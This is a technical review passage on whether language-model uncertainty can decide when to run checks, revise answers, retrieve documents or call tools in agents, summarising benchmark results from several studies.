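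Assuming that mistakes are independent makes unit tests look more reliable than they are. If no test covers an empty list, every program that fails only on empty lists will pass, and running the tests again won't help. A model judge may change its verdict when asked again, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that taking a vote over several verdicts can lower accuracy. In one example, 40% of attempts are right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and about 47% of wrong ones. For 60% of the wrong answers, the judge is more likely to accept than reject. A large vote accepts all of these, and the limit on accuracy falls from 56% to 50%.

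Uncertainty can help catch errors that an outside check misses. *Structural Verification for Reliable EDA Code Generation without Tool-in-the-Loop Debugging* (2026) describes a check on the structure of programs for chip-design software. Of the programs that passed the check, 20.0% still failed when run. Filtering out the most uncertain programs reduced the failure rate to 6.7%.

### Using doubt to ration checks

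Some checks are too slow or expensive to apply to every answer. A large test suite can take hours, and an expert's review costs money. A system can instead use a cheap doubt signal to choose which answers to check, and revise only those that fail. If the check works equally well on doubtful and confident answers, the gain is:

gain = (1 − a)·h₁·h₂·r − a·f₁·f₂·d

The doubt signal has hit rate h₁ and false-alarm rate f₁, and the check has hit rate h₂ and false-alarm rate f₂. The combined hit rate is h₁h₂ and the combined false-alarm rate is f₁f₂, so a right answer is at risk only if both the signal and the check flag it. The next table applies this to the example at 80% accuracy, using the test that flags 95% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. The two gates use different thresholds on the same doubt signal.

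| | Answers selected per 1,000 | Gain if all are revised (points) | Gain if only failures are revised (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gate (h₁ = 0.60, f₁ = 0.15) | 240 | +2.4 | +3.4 |
| Loose gate (h₁ = 0.90, f₁ = 0.50) | 580 | +1.4 | +5.1 |
| No gate | 1,000 | −2.0 | +5.6 |

The strict gate is better without a test, because the loose one sends half of the right answers to revision. When a test is available, a false alarm from the doubt signal leads to little more than an extra test run, so the operator can set a much looser threshold. The loose gate then achieves about 90% of the gain from testing every answer, with 42% fewer initial tests.

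Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, show that the best policy of this kind has two thresholds when the score from the easier check is well calibrated. The system accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the more demanding check. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is as bad as running 10 of the more demanding checks, and rejecting a right one is as bad as running 4. Running that check is then worthwhile when the chance that the answer is right is between 25% and 90%.

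The algorithm adjusts the thresholds as results arrive. It also sends a few confidently accepted or rejected answers, chosen at random, to the resource-intensive check. Without these spot checks, the system could not detect that its confident decisions had become unreliable.

On small Sudoku puzzles, where a model filled in one digit at a time, checking every step solved 44.2% of the puzzles with an average of 5.32 resource-intensive checks each. The selective policy solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and the lightweight score alone solved 33.6%. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest maths problems, where the lightweight score was less decisive: two checks per problem gave 60% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for 2.8 checks. This framework defines the resource-intensive check as correct, so the results don't cover incomplete tests or unreliable judges.

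A doubt signal may also be too weak to use for choosing which answers to check when the budget is limited. In *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, Yang (2026) simulated a budget that was 10% of what checking every answer would require, and measured how many of the checked answers were wrong.

| Checked answers that were wrong (%) | Random choice | One doubt threshold | Separate thresholds by cost |
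|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 55.1 | 63.6 | 67.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B, programming | 63.0 | 71.2 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, programming | 51.3 | 51.1 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 24.2 | 52.4 | 32.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B, maths | 60.5 | 84.8 | 79.9 |

Yang found that a single threshold on the doubt score worked well on maths but did no better than chance for GPT-4o-mini on programming. The same score could be informative for checks that needed few resources and nearly useless for those that needed many, or the reverse. Grouping checks by the resources they needed and setting a separate threshold for each group helped on programming but hurt on maths. Yang added random noise to the signals and labels, which probably made the doubt signals look weaker than they were. The study measured only how well the signals identified errors, not whether a model could then repair them.

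*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested selective checking on 500 software bugs. A 4-billion-parameter model scored each action that a coding agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent proposed alternatives and the small model chose among them. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent, checking alternatives at 3.4% of steps raised the share of bugs fixed from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the original cost. When the agent's own model compared alternatives at every step, it fixed 75.3% of bugs at 3.35 times the original cost.

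The gain of 1.7 points is not much larger than the variation between runs, and the cost figure leaves out the small model. The checker is also a model rather than a test, so it can make the same mistakes as the agent. But the comparison suggests that checking a few well-chosen steps can work at least as well as checking all of them.

Selective checking is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy more than using the same computation on the first answer would. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026), Qwen3-4B wrote and carried out checks on its own answers to competition maths problems, without outside information. Checking selected answers gave 76.3% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for checking every answer. Doubling the length limit for the first answer gave 76.0% without checks and used 28% fewer tokens than selective checking.

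## Should doubt trigger a search for evidence?

A failed test shows that an answer is wrong, but the model still has to come up with the right one. A search can supply it. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system uses the question to search a collection of documents and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt before the model answers. If a passage gives 1927 as the year Australia's parliament moved to Canberra, the model can answer correctly even if it never learned the date.

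Unlike a test, though, a search doesn't show whether the first answer is right, and the passages it returns may be irrelevant or wrong. Searching can therefore damage right answers as well as repair wrong ones. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) measured both effects on about 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Qwen3 models answered each question from memory, then again with five passages. In one setting, the passages came from a few documents that were supplied with the question and usually contained the answer. In the other, they came from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from the published figures.

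| | From memory (%) | With five passages (%) | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, supplied documents | 54.1 | 84.1 | 73% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 54.1 | 55.5 | 32% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, Wikipedia | 68.2 | 61.6 | 29% | 23% |

Searching for every question is hard to improve on when the model searches the supplied documents. Searching Wikipedia for every question overturned about a quarter of the right answers. Because the larger model had more right answers to begin with, its score fell by 6.6 points overall.

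Even a true passage can mislead a model. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which distracting passages did harm but random ones didn't. Irrelevant passages from strong search systems also caused more mistakes than those from weak ones, probably because they look more relevant. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) adds that models tend to favour text in the prompt even when it contradicts what they have learned.

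Searching can also lead a model to answer questions that have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the models declined to answer 53.6% of the time without search and 47.7% with it. These are averages of the individual models' scores, and the paper gives the figure without search as 54.7%. One 3-billion-parameter model accounted for nearly two thirds of the fall, and the other eight lost 2.5 points on average. Resource use per correct response, counting both tokens and search calls, doubled.

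### How doubt triggers a search

The simplest trigger is to ask the model whether it knows the answer and search only if it says no. This is one of the methods in *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2023). But a model may greatly overestimate what it knows. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B judged whether each question needed a search. It requested one for 0.1% of the questions, although it could answer only 23% from memory.

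*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) describes other early methods that used token probabilities. FLARE, from 2023, monitors the probability of each token as the model writes. If the model writes "Parliament moved to Canberra in 1913" and the probability of "1913" is below a set threshold, the system runs a search, adds the retrieved passages to the prompt, and has the model rewrite that part. The model then continues until the next doubtful token. DRAGIN, from 2024, works similarly but ignores common words such as "the". It also chooses its search terms using attention weights, which reflect how strongly the model draws on each earlier word.

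*SeaKR* (2024) measures doubt from the model's internal states and uses it to trigger a search and then to choose among the retrieved passages. In one example, the model gave a wrong birthday for the film director Alejandro Jodorowsky, and high doubt triggered a search. The top-ranked passage didn't help, but the passage that reduced the model's doubt the most contained the information it needed.

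Many later systems generate a complete first answer before deciding whether to search. Sah and colleagues base that decision on the model's stated confidence. *Decide Then Retrieve* uses the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and, in its main setting, searches unless that mean is at least 99.9%.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to produce a better trigger. One version states a confidence p after answering. During training, the reward is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2qp − p². This is highest when p = q, so training favors reporting the true chance of being right.

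The other version writes a marker for "uncertain" while it reasons. A right answer scores 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scores −2 without the marker and 0 with it, so the marker raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%. A small classifier then uses the model's internal state around the marker to determine whether to search.

A system that can search repeatedly must decide after each search whether to search again. *MetaRAG* (2026) describes this as deciding whether the evidence gathered so far is enough to answer the question.

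### A replay with fixed evidence

Comparing two triggers is difficult because each leads to different searches, passages and answers. Chhikara removed these differences with a method called matched trajectory replay. For each question, a fixed plan supplied up to three batches of passages, mixing those that the dataset marks as supporting the answer with distractors that look relevant. Each model gave an answer and a confidence score before seeing any passages and again after each batch.

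Chhikara stored these answers and replayed them through two gates, both with a threshold of 0.7 and a limit of three retrievals. One gate uses the model's raw confidence and the other uses recalibrated confidence, so any difference in the results comes only from the confidence scores.

The table counts abstentions and escalations as withheld answers, which earn no credit. "Retrievals" is the average number of batches per question.

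| | Never retrieve (%) | Always three (%) | Raw gate (%) | Retrievals, raw | Calibrated gate (%) | Retrievals, calibrated | Coverage, calibrated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 39.1 | 83.0 | 42.1 | 0.07 | 46.3 | 2.44 | 55.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 51.6 | 89.3 | 70.7 | 0.44 | 78.7 | 1.43 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 43.8 | 87.5 | 60.9 | 0.42 | 75.9 | 1.40 | 95.0 |
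| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 10.6 | 54.9 | 15.9 | 0.26 | 3.3 | 2.92 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 21.0 | 61.7 | 45.6 | 1.16 | 28.9 | 2.59 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 13.1 | 60.3 | 41.7 | 1.10 | 38.8 | 2.14 | 65.3 |

Always retrieving all three batches gave the most correct answers in every case. Mistral's raw gate did especially badly on HotpotQA because the model was overconfident. Its reported confidence was nearly always at least 70%, so the gate almost never retrieved anything.

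Using the raw scores, the gate still chose questions for retrieval better than chance, but it stopped far too early. GPT-OSS reached 70.7% on HotpotQA with 0.44 retrievals per question, while retrieving one batch for a random 44% of the questions would have given about 63%.

In all six cases, recalibration raised accuracy by 16 to 41 points among the answers given. Overall accuracy rose by 4 to 15 points on HotpotQA but fell by 3 to 17 points on MuSiQue, where the calibrated gate withheld many more answers.

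The gate withheld many right answers. It withholds an answer only after the third batch, when the model has seen the same passages as under the always-three policy. Mistral's third answer was right for 54.9% of the MuSiQue questions, but the gate let through answers to only 7.3% of all the MuSiQue questions, so it withheld a right answer for at least 47.6% of them.

The calibration method helps explain this. Chhikara fitted the adjustment to answers given without passages, where it reduced the average gap between Mistral's confidence and its accuracy from 44.2 points to 2.5. The passages made the answers more reliable, but the gate still discounted the model's confidence as heavily. After the third batch of passages, the gap was 23.0 points with the adjustment and 15.4 without it, so an operator would need to recalibrate for each stage of retrieval.

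Withholding answers can still be worthwhile if wrong ones do enough harm. With three batches for every MuSiQue question, Mistral got 54.9% right and 45.1% wrong. With the calibrated gate, it got 3.3% right and 4.0% wrong, and withheld the rest. If a withheld answer counts as zero, the gate is better only if a wrong answer does at least 1.26 times as much harm as a right one does good. On HotpotQA, that ratio would have to be at least 4.8.

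These results probably overstate the benefit of always retrieving, because the plans included passages known to support the answer, which a real search engine would sometimes miss. The fixed plans also can't show how a model would have changed its search terms after reading the first passages.

### The value of another search

Across the three models in Chhikara's replay, a new batch of passages corrected a wrong answer in 17.7% of steps and made a right answer wrong in 3.6%. Another retrieval therefore helped on average, but we can't tell from these figures which questions needed one.

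For a single question, the value of another search is:

value = (1 − p)·r − p·d − c

The chance that the current answer is right is p, and r, d and c are the repair rate, damage rate and cost of a search for that question. The model's confidence estimates only p. The other terms depend on what the documents contain, whether the search engine finds the relevant ones and how the model uses them. For example, a model may rightly have little confidence in an answer that no document could correct.

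The HotpotQA results show how much r and d can vary. The second batch slightly lowered accuracy for all three models, while the third raised it by 12 to 17 points. These questions combine several facts, so the third batch may often have supplied the last fact needed. A gate that used only confidence after the first batch could not have predicted either change.

Dong and colleagues found that a model's confidence in its answer from memory helped decide whether to search but not how many passages to read. They took the questions where extra passages changed whether the answer was right, and tested whether low confidence could distinguish the answers the passages corrected from those they made wrong. For the first passage, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.74 across seven settings. For the step from one passage to five, it was between 0.44 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

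Sah and colleagues found that stated confidence was a similarly modest predictor of whether retrieval would improve an answer (AUROC 0.63). Their gate scored 0.483 on their word-overlap measure, while a perfect choice between never and always searching would have scored 0.523.

The retrieved passages can provide better information about r and d. In two of the settings with supplied documents, Dong and colleagues found that the search system's relevance scores predicted the benefit of reading more, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.61. The scores didn't help in the other settings.

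*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) compared several ways to predict whether retrieval would improve an answer. Predictors that used only the question and word statistics from the document collection were useless. Trained predictors that also used the retrieved passages did much better, and the best one used the model's answers too. But a system has to search before it can use these trained predictors, so they can prevent bad passages from spoiling an answer but can't reduce the number of searches.

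*BELIEFRAG* (2026) separately estimates whether the current evidence is sufficient and whether further retrieval is worthwhile, and updates both estimates as evidence arrives.

### Gates that beat always searching

Several studies have nevertheless found that using a doubt signal to decide when to search can produce more accurate answers than never searching or searching for every question. The scores in this table use different measures of accuracy, so they are comparable only within a row.

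| | Never search | Always search | Gate | Questions searched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues, stated confidence | 40.1 | 46.7 | 48.3 | 79 |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues, token entropy, single-fact questions | 41.9 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 65 |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues, token entropy, multi-fact questions | 23.7 | 29.5 | 29.7 | 98 |
| *Decide Then Retrieve*, Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8 | 37.8 | 37.9 | 92 |
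| *Decide Then Retrieve*, Qwen2.5-72B | 31.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 84 |
| Guo and colleagues, trained confidence | 25.9 | 28.4 | 41.6 | 48 |

Most of the gains over always searching are small. In the study by Sah and colleagues, the gate scored higher in 16 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. After correction for multiple tests, only three differences were significant, two in favour of the gate and one against it.

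Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared eight published retrieval systems with 27 simpler uncertainty measures, using Llama-3.1-8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. The simple measure in the table is the highest entropy of any token in the first answer. On questions that need only one fact, using this measure to decide when to search scored 48.9% with 0.65 searches per question. DRAGIN scored 48.1% with 2.15 searches, and FLARE scored 44.5% with 1.85. These figures are all averages of the published scores for three datasets. The comparison may slightly favour the simple measures, because they trained several classifiers on each measure and reported the best.

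On questions that combine several facts, DRAGIN did better, with 34.0% accuracy and 2.88 searches per question. The simple gate searched at most once and reached 29.7%. DRAGIN's advantage probably came from searching several times rather than from choosing the right moments. IRCoT, which doesn't use a doubt signal and searches after each reasoning step until it reaches an answer, scored 34.3% with 3.97 searches. DRAGIN's signal was also poor at identifying questions that the model couldn't answer from memory, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58.

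The published comparison for *Decide Then Retrieve* overstates the benefit of its gate. With the 7B model, the full system scored 37.9%, compared with 35.8% for ordinary retrieval on every question, but most of that gain came from a better way of finding passages. The system searches once with the question and once with a short text that the model writes about it, then keeps the passages that best match both. This method scored 37.8% without the gate. For the 7B model, the gate's main benefit was avoiding 8% of searches without lowering accuracy. It helped the 72B model more on TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 64.6% to 66.2% with searches on 71% of the questions.

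### The large gain from trained triggers

The result from Guo and colleagues stands out. Their confidence-trained model scored 41.6% while searching for fewer than half of the questions, and the version with the marker scored 40.9% with searches on 61%. In the same test, DRAGIN scored 32.7% with a search rate of 77%, and FLARE scored 20.8% with a rate of 99%. (The confidence-trained model's scores on the five datasets actually average 43.6%, not the published 41.6%.)

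The scores for never searching and always searching come from the untrained model. Training changed the model's answers as well as when it searches, so the comparison doesn't show how much choosing when to search helps. It lacks a baseline in which the trained model searches for every question.

The results on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, suggest that the trigger can't explain the whole gain. The untrained model scored 29.2% without searching. The confidence-trained model searched for 25.0% of the questions and scored 52.4%. If training had left the answers from memory unchanged, at least 93% of those searches would have had to correct a wrong answer. That is implausible because searching for every question lowered the untrained model's score to 25.4%. The trained model must have answered many more questions correctly without searching, or the answer format must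 have affected the scores.

Even so, training clearly made the model's stated confidence a better signal. The share of its wrong answers given with more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% before training to 3.2% afterwards. Using the untrained model's stated confidence to decide when to search led to searches on 13% of the questions and a score of 21.8%, below the 25.9% for never searching.

### What selective search can gain

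As with revision, selection can raise accuracy only if searching both repairs and damages answers. Dong and colleagues prove that a perfect gate's advantage over the better of never and always searching is:

maximum gain = the smaller of (1 − a)·r and a·d

For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this is 13.2 points with Wikipedia and 3.7 points with the supplied documents. When allowed an average of up to two passages per question, the confidence gate gained 5.1 points with Wikipedia and 1.1 with the supplied documents. In Chhikara's replay, new evidence rarely made an answer worse, so the main benefit a gate could offer was fewer retrievals.

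The quality of the search system also affects where the threshold should be. Under a simple rule in *Decide Then Retrieve*, a search is worthwhile when the chance of finding the right passages, multiplied by the chance of answering correctly from them, exceeds the chance of answering correctly from memory. If those first two chances are 60% and 80%, the system should search when the model has less than a 48% chance of being right. With a search engine that finds the right passages 90% of the time, the cut-off rises to 72%. (The rule assumes that the model always answers wrongly when the search fails.)

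Overconfidence can keep a gate from searching even when search works well. On Natural Questions, Gemini reported complete certainty for more than half of the questions, so Sah and colleagues' gate skipped those searches even at its strictest threshold, which triggers a search whenever reported confidence is below 100%. The gate scored 0.368, while always searching scored 0.415. On TriviaQA, the same threshold skipped 81% of the searches, and the gate scored 0.765, better than both never searching (0.756) and always searching (0.742).

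### Saving searches and saving time

A gate can be useful without improving accuracy if searches are expensive or limited. In *L-RAG* (2026), a gate that uses token entropy made 8% fewer searches than standard retrieval and reached 78.2% accuracy, compared with 77.8%. A looser setting avoided 26% of searches with similar accuracy. A stronger retrieval set-up that searched every time was more accurate than the gate, at 79.8%.

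The case for a gate is strongest when retrieval is tightly limited. Dong and colleagues allowed an average of half a passage per question and compared the gate with the best policy that ignored confidence, such as retrieving one passage for a random half of the questions. The gate did better in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with the supplied documents, random selection would give about 66% accuracy and the gate about 73%.

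The gate's advantage mostly disappeared with the supplied documents once the limit reached one passage per question. Reading two or three passages for every question could then beat the gate, by 1.3 points on TriviaQA and 2.1 points on Natural Questions. Studies that compare a gate only with reading five passages every time don't test this simpler alternative.

Fewer searches also don't necessarily mean faster answers, because measuring doubt requires generating a first answer. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with the supplied documents, that took about 107 milliseconds, compared with 146 for retrieving one passage and answering from it. A gate that searches only when the first answer is doubtful therefore has to skip more than 107/146, or 73%, of the searches to be faster than always searching.

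Dong and colleagues also compared policies with the same average time, estimated for a single graphics processor answering one question at a time. With a limit of two passages per question, the TriviaQA gate lost 3.0 points with the supplied documents but gained 4.4 with Wikipedia. With Wikipedia, it skipped the search for 61% of the questions and returned the answer already generated.

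## Does doubt help agents decide when to use tools or reconsider?

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps. At each step, the model chooses an action, such as running a search or sending a message, based on everything that has happened so far. A program then carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt.

An early error can therefore affect every later decision. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp in a simulated house. It found the bowl on a desk with no lamp. It kept picking up the bowl, examining it and putting it back, rather than looking elsewhere, until it reached the 50-step limit. Its stated confidence never fell below 65%.

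Small error rates also compound over many steps. If each step has a 98% chance of going right and no error can be undone, a 50-step run succeeds about 36% of the time.

Multiplying well-calibrated confidence estimates for single steps can give the wrong confidence for a whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives the example of two steps that each succeed half the time, so 50% confidence in each is calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25% for the run. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the run succeeds 50% of the time, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds.

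An agent can use doubt to decide whether to answer directly or call a tool, and whether to reconsider an action before taking it.

### Answering directly or calling a tool

The Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent (2024) was an early attempt to use doubt to guide an agent's decisions. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, say it builds uncertainty into the agent's cycle of thinking, acting and observing, and uses that uncertainty to guide tool use.

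Many newer models can request a tool without a separate gate. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make these requests when the tool actually helps. Seven models answered 500 prompts asking them to describe entities mentioned in real chat logs. Each model answered without web search, with compulsory search, and with the choice of whether to search.

The table gives scores from 0 to 1, with the share of requests searched in brackets. The "random" column, calculated from the published scores, shows what searching for the same share of requests at random would achieve.

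| | Never search | Always search | Model's choice | Random, same rate | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 (51%) |
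| Gemma-3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 (39%) |

No model scored higher when it chose when to search than when it searched every time. GPT-OSS and Qwen3-30B-A3B clearly chose better than chance, and Qwen3-30B-A3B nearly matched its score from searching every time with 44% fewer searches. Llama always searched and Mistral never did, so neither was selective. GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the requests and scored the same as it did without search.

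The last column overstates what a gate could achieve because it takes the higher of two scores for each request, and so counts lucky answers as good decisions. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which ran with more randomness than the other models.

Wu and colleagues distinguish the need for a tool (whether the model answers badly without it) from its benefit (whether the tool improves the answer). They rated the factual accuracy of 500 GPT-OSS answers as low, middle or high. Without search, 350 answers were low or middle, and search moved only 44% of these to a higher level. Search also moved 32% of the 150 high answers to a lower level. Even if the model could identify its inadequate answers perfectly and searched only for those, more than half of its searches would not clearly improve the answer.

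They also trained probes on the models' activations. The probes that predicted need were generally more accurate than the models' own reports and improved average scores for all six open models when the number of calls was limited. The probes that predicted benefit were unreliable. Need depends only on the model and the question, while benefit also depends on what the tool returns. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar gap for revision.

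Using a tool can also distort the model's confidence in its final answer. Bouchard and Chauhan cite research in which tools that supply evidence made agents overconfident, while tools that verify answers could reduce that overconfidence. A model can therefore be underconfident when deciding whether to call a tool but overconfident in its final answer. Gemma searched for 92% of the requests, although searching helped with only 59%, which suggests it was underconfident about answering without a search. If a search then returns a plausible but wrong page, the same model may be overconfident in its answer. Lowering all of its confidence scores might correct this overconfidence, but it would make the model search even more.

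### Building uncertainty into training

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to call a tool, but it can also make the model more confident when it is wrong. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for missing information and saying that it can't help. They measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is high when the model gives its own words low probabilities.

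Ordinary training, which rewarded only the decision, raised the share of wrong decisions that were made with low uncertainty from 34.5% to 70.2%, so a gate based on perplexity would miss most of the trained model's errors.

Their alternative, TRUST, includes uncertainty in the reward. For each prompt, the model produces several responses, and the system calculates:

m = average perplexity of wrong decisions − average perplexity of right decisions

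c = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/0.1))

reward = format score + answer score + c · decision score

The decision score is 3 for the right kind of action, 2 for a near miss such as answering directly instead of calling a tool, and 1 otherwise. This score is multiplied by c. If wrong decisions have a perplexity 0.1 higher than right ones, c is 0.73 and a right decision gets about 2.2 points. If wrong decisions have a perplexity 0.1 lower, c is 0.27 and a right decision gets about 0.8. All responses to one prompt share the same c, so it mainly changes how much the decision counts compared with the format and the answer.

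The next table shows results on When2Call, a test of these four decisions.

| (%) | Accuracy | Hallucinated tool calls | False direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.4 | 41.5 | 17.1 |
| Ordinary training | 72.5 | 5.7 | 24.8 |
| TRUST | 80.8 | 17.8 | 5.1 |

TRUST was more accurate overall, but it hallucinated about three times as many tool calls as ordinary training. Ordinary training had reduced hallucinated calls partly by making the model answer directly when it shouldn't.

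On BFCL-V4, a broader test of tool use, the overall score was 38.6 before training, 39.0 after ordinary training and 48.0 with TRUST. The score on multi-turn tasks fell from 52.0 to 22.8 after ordinary training, but only to 49.6 with TRUST. Much of TRUST's advantage over ordinary training therefore came from preserving a skill the model already had.

### Pausing to reconsider an action

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* introduces AUQ, a method that uses an agent's stated confidence to decide when it should reconsider. At every step, the agent proposes an action, states its confidence and explains its doubts. AUQ keeps the confidence and the explanation in the agent's memory, so they can influence later steps.

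If confidence is below a threshold, 85% by default, the agent doesn't carry out the action. Instead, the system returns the agent's explanation and asks for a better response. It does this three times in parallel, with up to three rounds of revision each, and then scores every proposed action:

score = sum of the confidences of the reflections that propose it / 3

Suppose two reflections propose going to a shelf, with confidences of 85% and 80%, and one proposes examining the desk, with 90%. The shelf scores 0.55 and the desk 0.30, so the agent goes to the shelf. The agent can choose its original action only if a reflection proposes it again.

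In the bowl task, the AUQ agent also began by looking around the desk. At its fourth step it proposed looking again, with 80% confidence, and noted that it hadn't found the lamp. After reflecting, it went to a shelf instead, and it found the lamp and finished in ten actions.

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues tested AUQ on 140 household tasks from ALFWorld, the simulated house, and 140 shopping tasks from WebShop, a simulated online store. ReAct is a standard agent that alternates reasoning and actions without reviewing them.

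| Tasks completed (%) | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.6 | 29.3 |
| Reflect at every step | 66.4 | 33.4 |
| Vote among six samples at every step | 69.5 | 37.1 |
| AUQ, memory only | 65.7 | 31.4 |
| AUQ, reflection only | 72.9 | 38.6 |
| AUQ, both | 74.3 | 42.9 |

On ALFWorld, AUQ completed 20 tasks that ReAct failed (39% of ReAct's failures) but failed 5 that ReAct completed (5.6% of ReAct's successes). The paper's main text gives 14.3% and 3.6% because it divides by all tasks. In one of the 5 losses, the agent had correctly found a pen, but during reflection it questioned whether the pen was a pencil and left to search a drawer.

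AUQ's lead over voting is less certain. It amounts to about seven tasks on ALFWorld and eight on WebShop, which could be chance.

### How much does extra computation explain?

Voting does not use a doubt signal, but it achieved more than half of AUQ's gain over ReAct on both benchmarks, so extra computation could explain much of AUQ's improvement.

Comparing AUQ with the agent that reflected at every step is not a fair test of the gate. That agent reviewed each action once, after a general request to check it, while AUQ ran three reflections guided by its agent's own explanation. A better control would run AUQ's three reflections at every step or at randomly chosen steps.

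A test of different thresholds comes closest to this. The table shows results on ALFWorld when the agent could see its full history. The last column is calculated from the trigger rate, counting one ordinary response per step and at least three more whenever the agent reflects.

| Threshold | Steps with reflection (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Minimum responses per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35.2 | 87.1 | 2.1 |
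| 85% | 35.5 | 87.9 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 77.3 | 92.1 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 82.8 | 90.0 | 3.5 |

In the most successful setting, the agent reflected at more than three quarters of the steps, so the gate was not very selective. When the threshold rose from 85% to 90%, the share of steps with reflection more than doubled and the agent completed about six more tasks. At 95%, it completed three fewer than at 90%.

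The published number of model calls is lower than these estimates imply. At the 85% threshold, it is 1,000 for 2,814 steps, and almost exactly 1,000 of those steps triggered reflection. The total seems to include each set of three parallel reflections as one call and to exclude the ordinary response at each step.

Even so, AUQ probably used less computation than voting. At the 85% threshold, it needed between 2.1 and 4.2 responses per step, depending on the number of revision rounds, while voting needed six. If AUQ triggered revision about as often in the main comparison, any real lead it had over voting didn't come from generating more responses.

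Reflection also raised the agent's confidence in over 90% of cases in the threshold test. Elsewhere in the study, confidence often rose more in failed runs than in successful ones. Higher confidence after reflection is therefore poor evidence that the new action is better, but AUQ still saves that confidence in memory for later steps.

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues also applied AUQ to the planning stage of a system that writes research reports. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average report score rose from 50.6 to 52.0 out of 100. In one published example, reflection expanded the plan from four searches to nine, so some of this gain may come from searching more.

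AUQ did worse in tests by other researchers. Zhou and colleagues found that it lowered When2Call accuracy from 69.4% to 56.4% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 45.2% to 34.3% with an 8-billion-parameter one. AUQ's developers warn that stated confidence is less reliable in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, but the larger model is above that threshold.

In another test, Li, Duan and colleagues used AUQ's trigger without the rest of the method. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, the trigger changed two models' success rates by less than one point. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps, so few steps could fall below a confidence threshold.

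### Confidence during a long task

An agent's confidence is useful only if it adds to what simpler information already provides. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* compared stated confidence with a baseline that used only the step number. Across four models and three experiments, with runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than this baseline.

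The step number helps predict whether an agent will fail, because failing runs often continue to the step limit. An agent still looking for a lamp at step 45 of 50 will probably fail, whatever confidence it reports. On ALFWorld, the final confidence of AUQ agents separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.968, but the number of steps alone might have done nearly as well.

The study also found that agents could become overconfident late in a run, and that averaging over all steps hid this.

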